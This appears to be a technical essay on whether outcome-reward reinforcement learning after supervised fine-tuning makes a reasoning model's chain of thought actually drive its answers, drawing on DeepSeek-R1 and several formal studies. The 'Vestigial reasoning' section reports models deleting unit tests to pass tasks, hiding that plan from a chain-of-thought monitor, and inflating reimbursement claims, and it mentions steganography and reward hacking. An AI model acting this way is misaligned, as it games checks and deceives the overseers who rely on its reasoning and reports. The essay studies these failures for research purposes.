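# Does Reinforcement Learning After a Supervised Cold Start Make Imitated Reasoning Load-Bearing?

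## How a model is trained to reason, and what it means for the reasoning to be load-bearing

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives its final answer. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought. It usually sits between "think" tags, and on a hard problem it can run to thousands of tokens, the word-pieces that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known reasoning model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, with a detailed account of how it had trained the model.

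That training combines two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example traces and train the model to reproduce them token by token. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own traces, its outputs are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When the score comes from a program that checks the final answer, the method is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward is then an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on the trace. SFT on traces before RL is called a "cold start". Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, treat SFT followed by RLVR as the standard recipe for reasoning models.

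A model that learns to imitate written reasoning in the first stage might produce text that reads like a derivation but reach its answer some other way. An outcome reward doesn't score the derivation, so it isn't obvious that the second stage makes the answer depend on the imitated text.

### The DeepSeek-R1 pipeline

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes two main models, both built on DeepSeek-V3-Base. This base model has 671 billion parameters and was trained to predict text from web pages and e-books.

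DeepSeek made the earlier of the two, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone. It used a short template to tell the model to put its reasoning between think tags and its answer after them. For each question the model wrote 16 outputs, and simple rules scored each one for a correct answer and for the required format, with equal weight. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (The first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, gives the second figure as 71.0%.) The traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The text became longer and more reflective as the answers improved, but this doesn't show that the text produced the answers.

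R1-Zero was not wholly free of imitation either. The supplement to the Nature version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), acknowledges that some web pages in the base model's training data contained answers from OpenAI models, and that the base model had been trained on a good deal of written reasoning before RL began. "RL alone" therefore means only that DeepSeek added no fine-tuning on reasoning traces.

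R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-solution. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four stages, the first of which was a cold start on "thousands" of traces. Most of these came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek sampled several solutions for each prompt, kept those with correct answers and a readable format, and had human annotators rewrite some in a conversational first-person style. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. For very simple questions, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the traces from a few examples. One example was the sum 5 + 4, with a trace that starts with 5 and adds 4 to get 9.

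DeepSeek has given two accounts of why it used a cold start. The January 2025 version lists a more stable start to RL, readability, and better performance than R1-Zero. In the Nature supplement, DeepSeek calls the motivation "primarily product-driven" because users find a trace more engaging when it reads like a person thinking in the first person. Neither account lists making the answer depend on the trace as a reason. In the supplement, DeepSeek also warns that the style may lead to unwarranted trust from users, and that the vivid reasoning patterns mainly reflect heuristics it engineered.

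The first RL stage then trained the model on mathematics, code, science and logic. DeepSeek lists prompts that include 26,000 mathematics questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic problems and 17,000 programming-contest problems. The supplement's text adds 8,000 bug-fixing tasks, which its table seems to omit or count under another category. DeepSeek also added a language-consistency reward to the answer and format rewards, equal to the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language. This reward slightly reduced performance. Because it depended directly on the trace's wording, R1 was not trained on outcomes alone.

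DeepSeek then used the resulting checkpoint to generate new training data. It sampled several responses per prompt, kept only the correct ones (rejection sampling), and discarded traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This produced about 600,000 reasoning samples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 others from tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation. It then fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base afresh on all 800,000 samples. The weights from the first RL stage did not carry over into R1, so that stage influenced R1 only through the samples its checkpoint generated. R1 learned to imitate a very large set of traces and then went through one last RL stage.

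That last stage ran for 1,700 steps. DeepSeek kept the rule-based rewards for reasoning questions and used reward models for general requests. These models are networks trained to predict human preferences or to flag unsafe text. DeepSeek added the preference rewards only in the final 400 steps because using them for longer led to reward hacking, in which the score rises while the results get worse. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, while the harmlessness model scored both the summary and the trace.

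| Model or checkpoint | Starting weights | Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | RL only, 10,400 steps | 77.9% |
| R1-Dev1 | V3-Base | SFT on thousands of cold-start traces | 59.0% |
| R1-Dev2 | R1-Dev1 | First RL stage | 74.0% |
| R1-Dev3 | V3-Base | SFT on about 800,000 samples | 78.1% |
| R1 | R1-Dev3 | Last RL stage, 1,700 steps | 79.8% |

On this benchmark, imitating the 800,000 samples had already brought the model within two points of its final score. The last RL stage could still have changed how the model reaches its answers, since that can change while accuracy stays flat. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who peer-reviewed the Nature paper, told Science News that it was premature to draw conclusions about what goes on inside any DeepSeek model (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*).

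DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models, of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the same 800,000 samples. It trained these distilled models with SFT only, although it expected that adding RL would raise their scores substantially.

### What imitation trains

Take a question $q$ and a target text $z = (z_1, \ldots, z_T)$ that consists of a trace followed by an answer. Supervised fine-tuning lowers the loss

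$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid q, z_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta(z_t \mid q, z_{<t})$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the next token, given the question and all the target tokens before it. Pang and colleagues write the same objective as a maximum over the joined trace and answer. Each token contributes one term. The mathematics samples in DeepSeek's second round of SFT averaged about 6,100 tokens, while the answer to a competition problem takes only a few, so nearly all of the loss comes from the prose around the answer.

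The sum contains no term for whether the model can carry out the steps, or for whether the answer depends on them. Suppose a target trace contains the line "23 × 47 = 1,081, and let me check that". A model that can't multiply two-digit numbers will predict the four digits badly, but it can still lower its loss by learning that a product follows an equals sign and a check follows a product. When it generates its own trace, it will write fluently but put guesses where the results belong. A stronger model may instead work out the product directly from the question, and then it learns the trace as a separate piece of writing that comes before an answer it already has. DeepSeek's trace for 5 + 4 could easily be learned this way, since a model of that size hardly needs the sentence about starting with 5.

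Imitation can still produce reasoning that the model's answer depends on. When the last line of a trace contains the answer, copying that line is an easy way to predict the final tokens, and a model that learns to do this depends on at least that line. The loss measures only how well the model predicts the tokens, whether or not it uses the trace to do so.

How much a model relies on the reasoning it imitates depends largely on who wrote the traces. In DeepSeek's second round of SFT, the base model imitated text from a checkpoint trained from that same base model. A network of that size and kind could therefore perform the steps in the text, though annotators and DeepSeek-V3 had earlier edited the style. A distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters imitates a teacher several hundred times its size, which may get from one line to the next by a computation that the student cannot perform.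 The student is trained on both lines but isn't shown how to get from one to the other. Decorative reasoning is probably more common in such students, but this is a conjecture based on their capacity, and a teacher that spells out small steps could write traces that even a weak student can use.

### What the outcome reward trains

The simplest verifiable reward is 1 if the answer a program extracts from the model's output matches the reference answer, and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from its earlier paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024), to train on such rewards.

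GRPO scores each output in a group of outputs to the same question (16 in R1's case), subtracts the group's average score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the wider family of methods, notes that this advantage depends entirely on how an output compares with the others in its group. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct output has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes every token of an output with a positive advantage more likely and every token of an output with a negative advantage less likely, within limits on how far one update can move the model. A further penalty holds the model near a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest model every 400 steps. If all 16 outputs are correct, or all are wrong, every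 advantage is zero and the scores contribute nothing to the update.

Every token in one output has the same advantage. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) states this for right-or-wrong rewards, and it follows from the definition in DeepSeekMath. When the answer is right, the step that solved the problem, a false step that did no harm, and a remark such as "let me think" all receive equal credit. A blind guess on a four-option multiple-choice question is right one time in four, and the trace before a correct guess is rewarded too.

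In DeepSeekMath, DeepSeek also tried a finer-grained method, process supervision, which scores each reasoning step and credits a token with the scores of the steps from that point on. The company decided against this for R1 on the grounds that steps are hard to define, the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge, and a model can easily exploit the judge. Another finer-grained alternative was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older RL method that uses a second network to predict the final reward from a partial output. DeepSeek found PPO compute-intensive and ill-suited to long traces, in which the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote earlier.

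Giving all tokens equal credit doesn't determine whether traces become useful. In theory, if outputs whose answers follow from sound steps succeed more often than outputs whose answers ignore the steps, then over many groups the reward favours the first kind. It favours neither if both succeed equally often.

### Two models, one trace

A reasoning trace is load-bearing when the model uses its content, so that removing or changing the content changes the answer, and decorative when the answer stays the same.

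Suppose two models answer the question "A shop has 17 boxes of 6 eggs and 5 loose eggs. How many eggs does it have?" Both write the trace "17 × 6 = 102, and 102 + 5 = 107" and answer 107, so nobody could tell them apart from what they wrote. Model A gets the last sum by reading 102 from its trace and adding 5. Model B has already computed 107 in its internal layers by the time it finishes reading the question, and it writes the equations because its training examples contained such equations. If a researcher changes 102 to 112 in both traces, removes the text after it, and lets the models continue, Model A answers 117 while Model B still answers 107. With no trace at all, Model A has to guess, but Model B still answers 107.

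Real models won't divide so neatly, because dependence on the trace comes in degrees. A model may depend on some lines of its trace and not others, and it may need the trace for a twelve-step problem but not for the egg problem.

A trace can also be judged by whether a reader could recover the answer from it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, call this sufficiency and distinguish it from causal importance, their term for dependence. To measure sufficiency, they delete the answer from the trace and ask a second language model for the answer twice, once with the question in view and once without. The trace counts as sufficient if the two replies agree. They note that this standard is lenient because a trace can pass with steps missing. The egg trace is equally sufficient for Model A and Model B, even though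 Model B's answer does not depend on it. Another model might depend heavily on a little private shorthand that no reader could follow.

Disclosure, by contrast, is about whether the factors that changed the answer appear in the trace. Suppose the prompt for the egg question includes a note that the answer key gives 117. A model writes "17 × 6 = 112, and 112 + 5 = 117" and never mentions the note. The trace omits what drove the answer, but it may well be load-bearing if the model read 112 off the trace to get its final figure. A trace can therefore fail on disclosure and pass on dependence, or the reverse.

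### Four ways to test a trace

Truncation goes back to Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The experimenter cuts the trace short, forces the model to answer at once, and compares that answer with the one after the full trace. Yu and colleagues repeat the cut at every token and track how likely the final answer is at each point; if it is already as likely near the start as at the end, the trace contributed little. A related test, which *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) also credits to Lanham and colleagues, replaces the remaining steps with filler such as "(...)". Results from long traces need careful interpretation. A model may reach its answer halfway through and spend the rest on checks. The second half will then seem unnecessary, even though the model used the first half to reach its answer and the same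 habit of checking corrects mistakes on other questions.

Lanham and colleagues also introduced counterfactual insertion, in which a language model writes a mistake that is then placed in an otherwise ordinary trace. If the final answer follows the mistake, the trace was load-bearing at that point. The method can detect differences in how a model came by its reasoning. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) applied it to several ways of prompting and found that answers changed most often when the prompt had split the question into separate sub-questions. If the answer doesn't follow the mistake, the model may have ignored the trace, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it. This ambiguity matters for reinforcement learning because R1-Zero's training increased the use of words such as "wait" and "mistake", with which a model corrects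 itself. If a model follows fewer inserted errors after RL, its trace could be less load-bearing, or the model could be better at correcting errors. Distinguishing the two requires checking how the trace continues after the mistake.

Another approach compares the reasoning model with one that answers directly. The experimenter trains or prompts the same starting model to give only the answer, and if accuracy is just as good, the task did not require a trace. Everything else has to be held fixed. DeepSeek reports that R1 solved 61.8% of a set of 2024 competition problems with about 8,800 thinking tokens each, against 24.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o with 711 output tokens, but these are different models with different training, so we can't attribute the gap to the trace alone. Even a controlled comparison shows more about the task than about the trace. A model that could solve the problem without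 a trace may still rely on one when it is there, and any gain in accuracy may come from the extra computation that more tokens allow, regardless of their content.

Planted-hint tests measure disclosure. The experimenter asks a question with and without a hint toward some answer, selects the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer, and checks whether the trace mentions the hint. A trace that omits it has often been called "unfaithful". *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) challenges this label by taking cases that failed such a test and replacing the whole trace with three dots. If the answer then changes, it depended on the trace, even though the trace didn't mention the hint. A model's score on planted hints should therefore not be used to measure whether its answers depend on the trace.

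### Repair, entrenchment, or neither

The repair hypothesis is that an outcome reward turns decorative imitated traces into load-bearing ones. On hard problems, the argument goes, a model that uses its working will be right more often than one that doesn't, so the reward will gradually reinforce the habit. On this view, RL teaches the model to use the derivations that SFT taught it to write. If this is right, the same model should settle on its answers later in the trace after RL than before, and errors inserted into the trace should carry through to the answer more often unless the model openly corrects them. Its lead over a model that answers directly should also widen.

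According to the entrenchment hypothesis, an outcome reward keeps or strengthens traces that only narrate an answer reached another way. If the cold start has left a model that finds its answers directly and writes a plausible trace before them, each correct answer also earns reward for the trace, because the reward credits both equally. The penalty for straying from the reference copy gives the model no reason to drop the trace. RL may also make the model better at finding answers directly. Accuracy would then rise while the model settled on its answers earlier and the gap to a direct-answer model closed.

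Both could also be wrong as general claims, because the result may depend on the task and on the starting point. If a model can learn to answer in one step, it can earn reward without using the trace, but on tasks where it can't, it will earn little unless it uses the trace. The starting point matters because RL can only reinforce what the model already writes at least some of the time. A cold start whose steps the model can carry out gives RL something useful to reinforce, while one full of steps beyond the model's ability may not. Two laboratories could therefore run the same RL algorithm on the same base model and get opposite results, because one trained on simple counting problems and the other on olympiad problems, or because their cold starts came from different teachers.

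## What an outcome reward can and cannot do to a reasoning trace, in theory

An outcome reward does not score the trace, but it can still change which traces a model writes. The size of this effect depends on whether the model's answers already depend on its traces, as a short derivation shows.

### The trace term and the answer term

Write $q$ for a question, $t$ for a whole reasoning trace and $a$ for the final answer. A model with parameters $\theta$ writes the trace first and then the answer, with both the question and the trace in view, so the probability of an output is

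$$p_\theta(t, a \mid q) = p_\theta(t \mid q)\, p_\theta(a \mid q, t).$$

Let $r(a)$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $V(q,t) = \sum_a p_\theta(a \mid q,t)\, r(a)$ be the chance of a correct answer once the trace is written. Reinforcement learning moves $\theta$ in the direction that increases the expected reward, $J = \sum_t p_\theta(t \mid q)\, V(q,t)$. Since $J$ is a sum of products, its gradient has two parts:

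$$\nabla_\theta J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[(V(q,t) - \bar V(q))\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(t \mid q)\big]}_{\text{trace term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{t,a}\big[r(a)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a \mid q,t)\big]}_{\text{answer term}}$$

Here $\bar V(q)$ is the average of $V$ over the model's own traces. Subtracting it leaves the gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all traces sum to one for every $\theta$, so $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(t \mid q)$ averages to zero.

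The trace term makes a trace more likely if its $V$ is above average and less likely if it is below average. The answer term changes how the model draws an answer from the question and the trace. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BOW*, prove a version of this split for models that write out reasoning before predicting the next word of a text. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, derive the same two terms for general questions and interpret $V$ as the reward for the trace itself.

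If the answer doesn't depend on the trace, as with Model B in the egg problem, which has computed 107 before it writes anything, then $V$ is the same for every trace, so $V - \bar V$ is zero and the trace term vanishes in expectation. The answer term doesn't vanish, so accuracy can keep rising while the reward neither repairs nor removes the trace. Shen and colleagues write that the trace can become a "decorative byproduct", and that some models could earn the maximum reward with traces unrelated to the question. Their theorem describes what happens once answers don't depend on the trace, but it doesn't establish whether training leads to that state. Their remedy is to have a second model with fixed weights predict the word from the trace alone, and to use that prediction as the reward. This rewards traces that contain enough information to predict the word, whether or not the first model's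 answer depends on them.

Conversely, for any single question, $V$ can differ between two traces only if the model's answer depends on what is in them. A network's internal computation is deterministic (apart from small numerical effects), and the randomness comes from sampling tokens, so no hidden random variable could determine both the trace and the answer. In expectation, then, the trace term responds only to dependence that already exists. That dependence may be shallow. For example, a trace that states the right result with no working has a high $V$ if the model copies the result into its answer.

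Any new dependence of the answer on the trace would have to come from the answer term, $p_\theta(a \mid q,t)$, because that term describes how the answer depends on the trace. If the last line of the trace is often right and the model doesn't use it, learning to copy that line will increase the reward, but so will learning to compute the answer directly from the question. The formula doesn't favour either.

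The answer term can even weaken an existing link between the trace and the answer. Zhou and colleagues describe a trace that ends with "a total of 7 apples" when the correct answer is 6. They criticise two earlier training methods for pushing the model at full weight towards 6 after such a trace, which teaches it to contradict its own working. An ordinary outcome reward also pushes the model towards 6, but only in proportion to how often it already answers 6 after writing 7.

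### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. For some question, a model writes a useful trace with probability 0.2 and then answers correctly 90% of the time. Otherwise it writes a decorative trace and is right 30% of the time. Let $u$ be the probability of a useful trace, and suppose one adjustable number, the logit $s = \log\frac{u}{1-u}$, controls it. The expected reward is $J = u V_{\text{useful}} + (1-u) V_{\text{decorative}}$, and its slope with respect to the logit is

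$$\frac{dJ}{ds} = u(1-u)\,(V_{\text{useful}} - V_{\text{decorative}}) = 0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.096.$$

This slope is the push towards useful traces. The answer term also has a slope, which is the push on the logit of the correct answer. After a decorative trace, it equals $(1-u)V_{\text{decorative}}(1-V_{\text{decorative}})$, shown in the last column of the table.

| Regime | Share of useful traces | Accuracy after a useful trace | Accuracy after a decorative trace | Push towards useful traces | Push towards correct answers after decorative traces |
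|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 0.2 | 90% | 30% | 0.096 | 0.168 |
| Shortcut | 0.2 | 90% | 85% | 0.008 | 0.102 |
| No exploration | 0.001 | 90% | 30% | 0.0006 | 0.210 |

In the selection regime, useful traces are common enough, and improve accuracy enough, for the reward to make them more frequent. If the model learns to answer correctly 85% of the time without the trace, the push towards useful traces drops to a twelfth of its former size, even though they still do better than other traces. If only one sample in a thousand contains a useful trace, the push almost disappears, even though such a trace improves accuracy a lot.

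Selection and the shortcut compete from the start. In the first row, the push towards answering correctly after a decorative trace is already larger. The two figures are not directly comparable, because they refer to different logits, and one may be much harder to change than the other. To get from 30% to 85% without the trace on questions it hasn't seen, the model has to compute the answer inside the network, which is easy for the egg problem but may be impossible for an olympiad problem.

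Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a theorem about the selection regime under GRPO. They call a trace correct if it is logically accurate and complete, and incorrect otherwise. A correct trace leads to a correct answer with probability $\alpha$, and an incorrect one with probability $\beta$. If $\alpha > \beta$ and the groups are large, the average advantage is $(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)/\sigma$ for a correct trace and $-p(\alpha-\beta)/\sigma$ for an incorrect one, where $p$ is the share of correct traces and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Multiplying the advantage of a correct trace by $p$ gives the slope in the worked example, divided by $\sigma$. This division changes the size of the slope but not its sign, and with the numbers of the first row it turns 0.096 into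 about 0.19.

Wen and colleagues conclude from this that the share of correct traces rises throughout training. They also conjecture that the gap $\alpha-\beta$ widens, with $\alpha$ rising as reasoning gets sounder and $\beta$ falling as spurious correlations fade. The repair and entrenchment hypotheses disagree mainly about this conjecture. The shortcut regime is the case in which $\beta$ rises, because the model gets better at answering correctly after a bad trace.

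Their experiments compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after RL, counting a problem as solved only if the answer was right and another language model judged the trace correct. The RL-trained model did better at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Its traces were more often correct, but this doesn't settle what happens to $\beta$, because a trace can be correct even if the answer doesn't depend on it.

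### What a cold start can change

Supervised fine-tuning on traces sets the starting conditions for RL. The clearest benefit is to exploration. If a cold start raises the share of useful traces from one in a thousand to one in five, the push towards them grows 160-fold, and the chance that a group of 16 samples contains at least one rises from 1.6% to 97%.

That assumes the imitated traces are useful to the model. If the model cannot carry out the steps, its accuracy will stay near 30% however much the text looks like a derivation. Imitation will then have made the traces longer and more fluent without creating any difference in $V$ for the reward to select on.

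A cold start can also make the shortcut easier to learn. The fine-tuning examples contain answers as well as traces, so the model practices predicting the answer from everything before it, including the question. If the model can then answer most training questions directly, it begins RL in the shortcut regime. However, fine-tuning cannot change the limit on what a network of fixed depth can compute in one forward pass, the single run that produces one token. Some questions therefore have no shortcut.

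Wen and colleagues see the cold start as a way to improve $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With ideal pretraining, they argue, $\alpha$ would start near 1 and $\beta$ near 0, and RL could do the remaining training. In practice, developers often have to fine-tune the base model towards a proper distribution of reasoning first, which is how Wen and colleagues explain DeepSeek-R1's cold start. DeepSeek's own stated reasons were more about readability and a stable start.

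### What the derivation leaves out

The trace term and the answer term act on the same weights, so an update that improves the answer can also change the traces, and a habit that RL reinforces on one question will show up on others. For example, a model may need long traces to solve olympiad problems and learn from them to write long traces everywhere. Its trace for the egg problem would then contribute nothing to the answer, even though the model learned to write long traces on problems that needed them.

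An outcome reward can also affect style. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes a case where the reward depended only on the final answer, and a judge separately scored how closely each response resembled the output of the model's thinking mode. Among responses to the same question, correct ones ranked on average 3.0 percentile points higher on this score than wrong ones. A single gradient step computed from such responses moved the model's internal activations towards thinking mode. The difference in rank is small, and it is a correlation. For instance, responses in this style may contain more checking, and the checking may earn a reward that reinforces the rest of the style too.

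Sampling adds noise. If a model's answers don't depend on its traces and are right half the time, most groups of 16 will contain both right and wrong answers, and each update will favour whichever traces happened to come before the right ones. These effects cancel on average, but a finite training run can still drift. Zhou and colleagues remove this source of noise by rewarding each trace with the model's probability of giving the reference answer after it, which is $V$ itself when only one answer string counts as correct. They prove that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged and can't increase the variance of the gradient estimate. If the answer doesn't depend on the trace, every trace in a group then gets the same reward and the trace term is exactly zero.

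The penalty for straying from the reference copy matters too. If it is $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and $V$ is held fixed, the best distribution of traces is

$$p^*(t \mid q) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(t \mid q)\, e^{V(q,t)/\lambda}.$$

When $V$ is constant, this is the reference distribution, so decorative traces stay as the cold start left them. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the share of useful traces in the worked example would settle at 99% in the selection regime but 29% in each of the other two. DeepSeek loosened this constraint by updating the reference copy during training, while Zhou et al. and Shen et al. omitted the penalty.

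The trace term will lengthen traces where the extra computation in a longer trace raises $V$. If developers subtract a small amount of reward per token, the reward also depends directly on the trace's length. Training will then tend to shorten the traces of a model whose answers don't depend on them, because shortening them doesn't reduce its accuracy.

### Vestigial reasoning

The online essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues informally for the shortcut regime. Its author had expected RL to make traces efficient until every token helped, but came to believe that many passages are vestigial: they coincided with high reward at some point in training, and nothing later removed them.

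The main example is a model that approves or rejects loan applications, where the reward follows a hidden rule such as "approve only Canadians". Early in training, a trace that mentions the applicant's nationality as a reason to approve usually leads to approval, so it earns reward and becomes more common. Meanwhile, the model may learn to go from the nationality in the prompt to the decision in one forward pass. Once it can, mentioning nationality brings no extra reward. The essay describes this as a race between explicit and implicit reasoning, and the mixture of traces at convergence stays in place.

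Andy Arditi, who had studied this setting with colleagues, ran a test for the essay. The trained model followed the hidden rule 99.5% of the time with its reasoning trace. When he forced it to begin with its recommendation, it followed the rule 73.6% of the time, or 81.3% with a system prompt that asked only for a recommendation. The essay's author concludes that the reasoning was vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format.

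If approvals and rejections were about equally common, guessing would score about 50%, and the model without its trace kept only half to two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. The trace may have supplied the rest. The test also can't show whether the model uses its trace when it has one.

Arditi and colleagues' other results fit the trace term well. They varied the hidden rule and found that RL tended to make the model mention the relevant attribute more often if using it had correlated with correct answers before training, and less often if the correlation had been negative. Suppose the rule is to approve applicants whose net income is below zero. A model that mentions net income will nearly always treat a high income as a reason to approve, and so get the decision wrong. Traces that mention income have a below-average $V$, and RL suppresses them, even though the reward depends on income.

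The essay claims more than the derivation supports when it says that RL will reinforce a trace that came before a correct approval even if nationality played no part in the trace or in the model's internal computation. If the trace didn't affect the decision, its reinforcement for a given application averages out to zero, leaving only sampling noise and spillover from other applications. The essay's argument better explains why useless text survives than why it appears.

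One of the essay's examples is an OpenAI experiment in which a model could pass programming tasks by deleting the unit tests. Under an outcome reward, the model wrote a brief statement of this plan. When a monitor penalised such statements, the model wrote a long apparent attempt at the problem and then deleted the tests anyway. A commenter objected that a monitor's penalty is not an outcome reward, and guessed that on inputs like those in training, vestigial text would mostly disappear under a pure outcome reward with a length penalty. The author agreed that a length penalty would probably work but advised against it because it would also encourage steganography, the hiding of information in innocent-looking text.

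Another commenter had trained a model to file reimbursement claims, rewarding it for money received and using a monitor to penalise it for openly planning to lie. The model inflated its claims after traces that showed no plan to lie, and it still did so when the commenter deleted the trace. The commenter had failed to find a setting in which the behaviour both needed planning and persisted despite the monitor. These results are what one would expect if traces are decorative mainly on tasks that a model can do in one pass.

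A third commenter asked about a 20-line mathematical proof, which no model could produce in one step. The author answered that a model might do lines 1 to 5 in one pass, lines 6 to 10 in the next, and still write out all 20. The gradient split supports this, since one can apply it at any point in a trace and treat the next necessary line as the "answer". $V$ then depends only on the few lines that the model reads, not on those it skips over internally. So even on a task that requires a trace, most of the trace could be decorative.

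### A task with no shortcut

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that rules out the shortcut. The prompt lists, in arbitrary order, the links of two separate chains of $n$ points each, then gives a starting point. The model has to name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. It writes one point at a time, stops when it writes either chain's last point, and earns a reward of 1 if that point is the right one.

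Ran-Milo and colleagues first prove that the task needs a trace. For any fixed depth and any fixed number of steps, there is a chain length at which a transformer can't answer with near-perfect accuracy. The proof uses a known result that fixed-depth transformers with limited numerical precision can compute only what a certain class of shallow circuits can. It then shows that tracking a product of permutations of five objects, a problem believed to lie outside that class, can be rewritten as a question about chains. The result therefore depends on an unproved but widely accepted conjecture in complexity theory. It also doesn't rule out a deep network answering short chains directly.

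A trace can earn full reward without being efficient. The model could step back and forth along the correct chain any number of times before reaching the end. Ran-Milo and colleagues study which kind of trace RL produces in a transformer with a single linear layer. They assume that pretraining has left the model slightly more likely to step forwards than backwards, with some chance of jumping to the other chain.

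The answer depends on the training questions. If a fixed share of them start within a constant number of steps of the end of the chain, the model learns to walk forwards one point at a time, and the training time grows only as $n^2$. It then does so on chains of any difficulty, including from starting points it never saw in training. (Their proof also requires the remaining questions to start far from the end, a condition they think is unnecessary.) If every training question starts at a distance proportional to $n$, the model's behaviour stays practically unchanged for a time exponential in $n$.

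The proof treats the model's output as a random walk with three kinds of move: forwards, backwards and across to the other chain. After a jump that changes the distance to the end by two or more, the symmetry of the task makes both end points equally likely, so the average reward is one half whatever the model does next. When the start is far from the end, almost every walk includes such a jump, so nearly all traces have the same expected reward and the gradient is exponentially small. This is the no-exploration regime. Easy questions avoid this because they start near the end, where many walks finish without a jump and a forward step noticeably raises the expected reward.

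Ran-Milo and colleagues also tested the prediction on language models, using systems of arithmetic equations whose difficulty is the amount of reasoning needed to solve them. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 52.9% on problems of difficulty 15 after RL on only those problems, and 96.2% after RL on a mixture of difficulties 1 to 15. It still reached 91.6% on them when the mixture stopped at difficulty 10. They point out that too little training doesn't explain the 52.9%, because the training loss had already levelled off.

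A second experiment is closer to a cold start because the model first learned to imitate worked solutions to easier problems of the same kind. RL on problems of difficulty 20 alone then brought it to 43.15%, compared with 84.77% for RL on a mixture of difficulties. The model still needed easy questions during RL, even after imitating sound traces.

The proof excludes the case that matters for repair, an accurate model with a decorative trace. No such model is possible on long chains, and the one-layer model computes each new point from the last one it wrote, so any successful trace is load-bearing. The theorem shows that training on an outcome reward can produce such traces, given suitable questions. It can't show that training would favor them over a shortcut, because this setting has no shortcut.

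### A task that is only hard to learn without a trace

Many tasks lie between the chain problem and the egg problem, in that a network could compute the answer in one pass but is unlikely to learn how. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) studies one such task, the parity of $d$ bits, which is whether the number of ones is odd or even. A shallow transformer can represent this function without a reasoning trace, but learning it from questions and answers alone appears to take a number of examples exponential in $d$.

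A share $p$ of their training examples shows the running parity after each bit, and the rest give only the final answer. Next-token prediction, which SFT also uses, quickly teaches the model to produce correct long outputs, but it can only guess when it gives a short answer. When its outputs are sampled, the model therefore writes a long, correct output with probability $p$ and is right half of the time otherwise, for a total accuracy of $(1+p)/2$. If $p$ is below one third and the model always picks its most likely next token, it gives short answers and scores no better than chance.

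RL changes the mixture. Suppose each round keeps only correct outputs and trains the model to imitate them. All the long outputs survive but only half the short ones, so the share of long outputs becomes

$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p},$$

which doubles their odds. Starting from 1%, six rounds bring the share above one third, and from then on the model's most likely output is a long and correct one. Tsilivis and colleagues prove this for a series of linear predictors, and show that the whole procedure takes a number of steps polynomial in $d$ as long as long examples aren't exponentially rare.

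The reward in their theorem checks the whole chain, so it isn't strictly an outcome reward. Their experiments fill part of this gap. With 50 bits and $p = 0.25$, small transformers went from chance to 100% accuracy within a few rounds of GRPO that rewarded only the final token. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on grade-school mathematics problems, only 5% of which included working. RL that rewarded the answer and the format then quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned with working in every example.

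This is a pure case of the selection regime, with $V$ equal to 1 for long outputs and one half for short ones. It lasts only while the model cannot use the shortcut of computing parity in one step. With 11 or 12 bits, models learned the task through prolonged next-token training alone, presumably by using this shortcut. Once a model can use the shortcut, $V$ is the same for long and short outputs, and the trace has no advantage. Yu and colleagues found real tasks of this sort, which models learn equally well without a trace.

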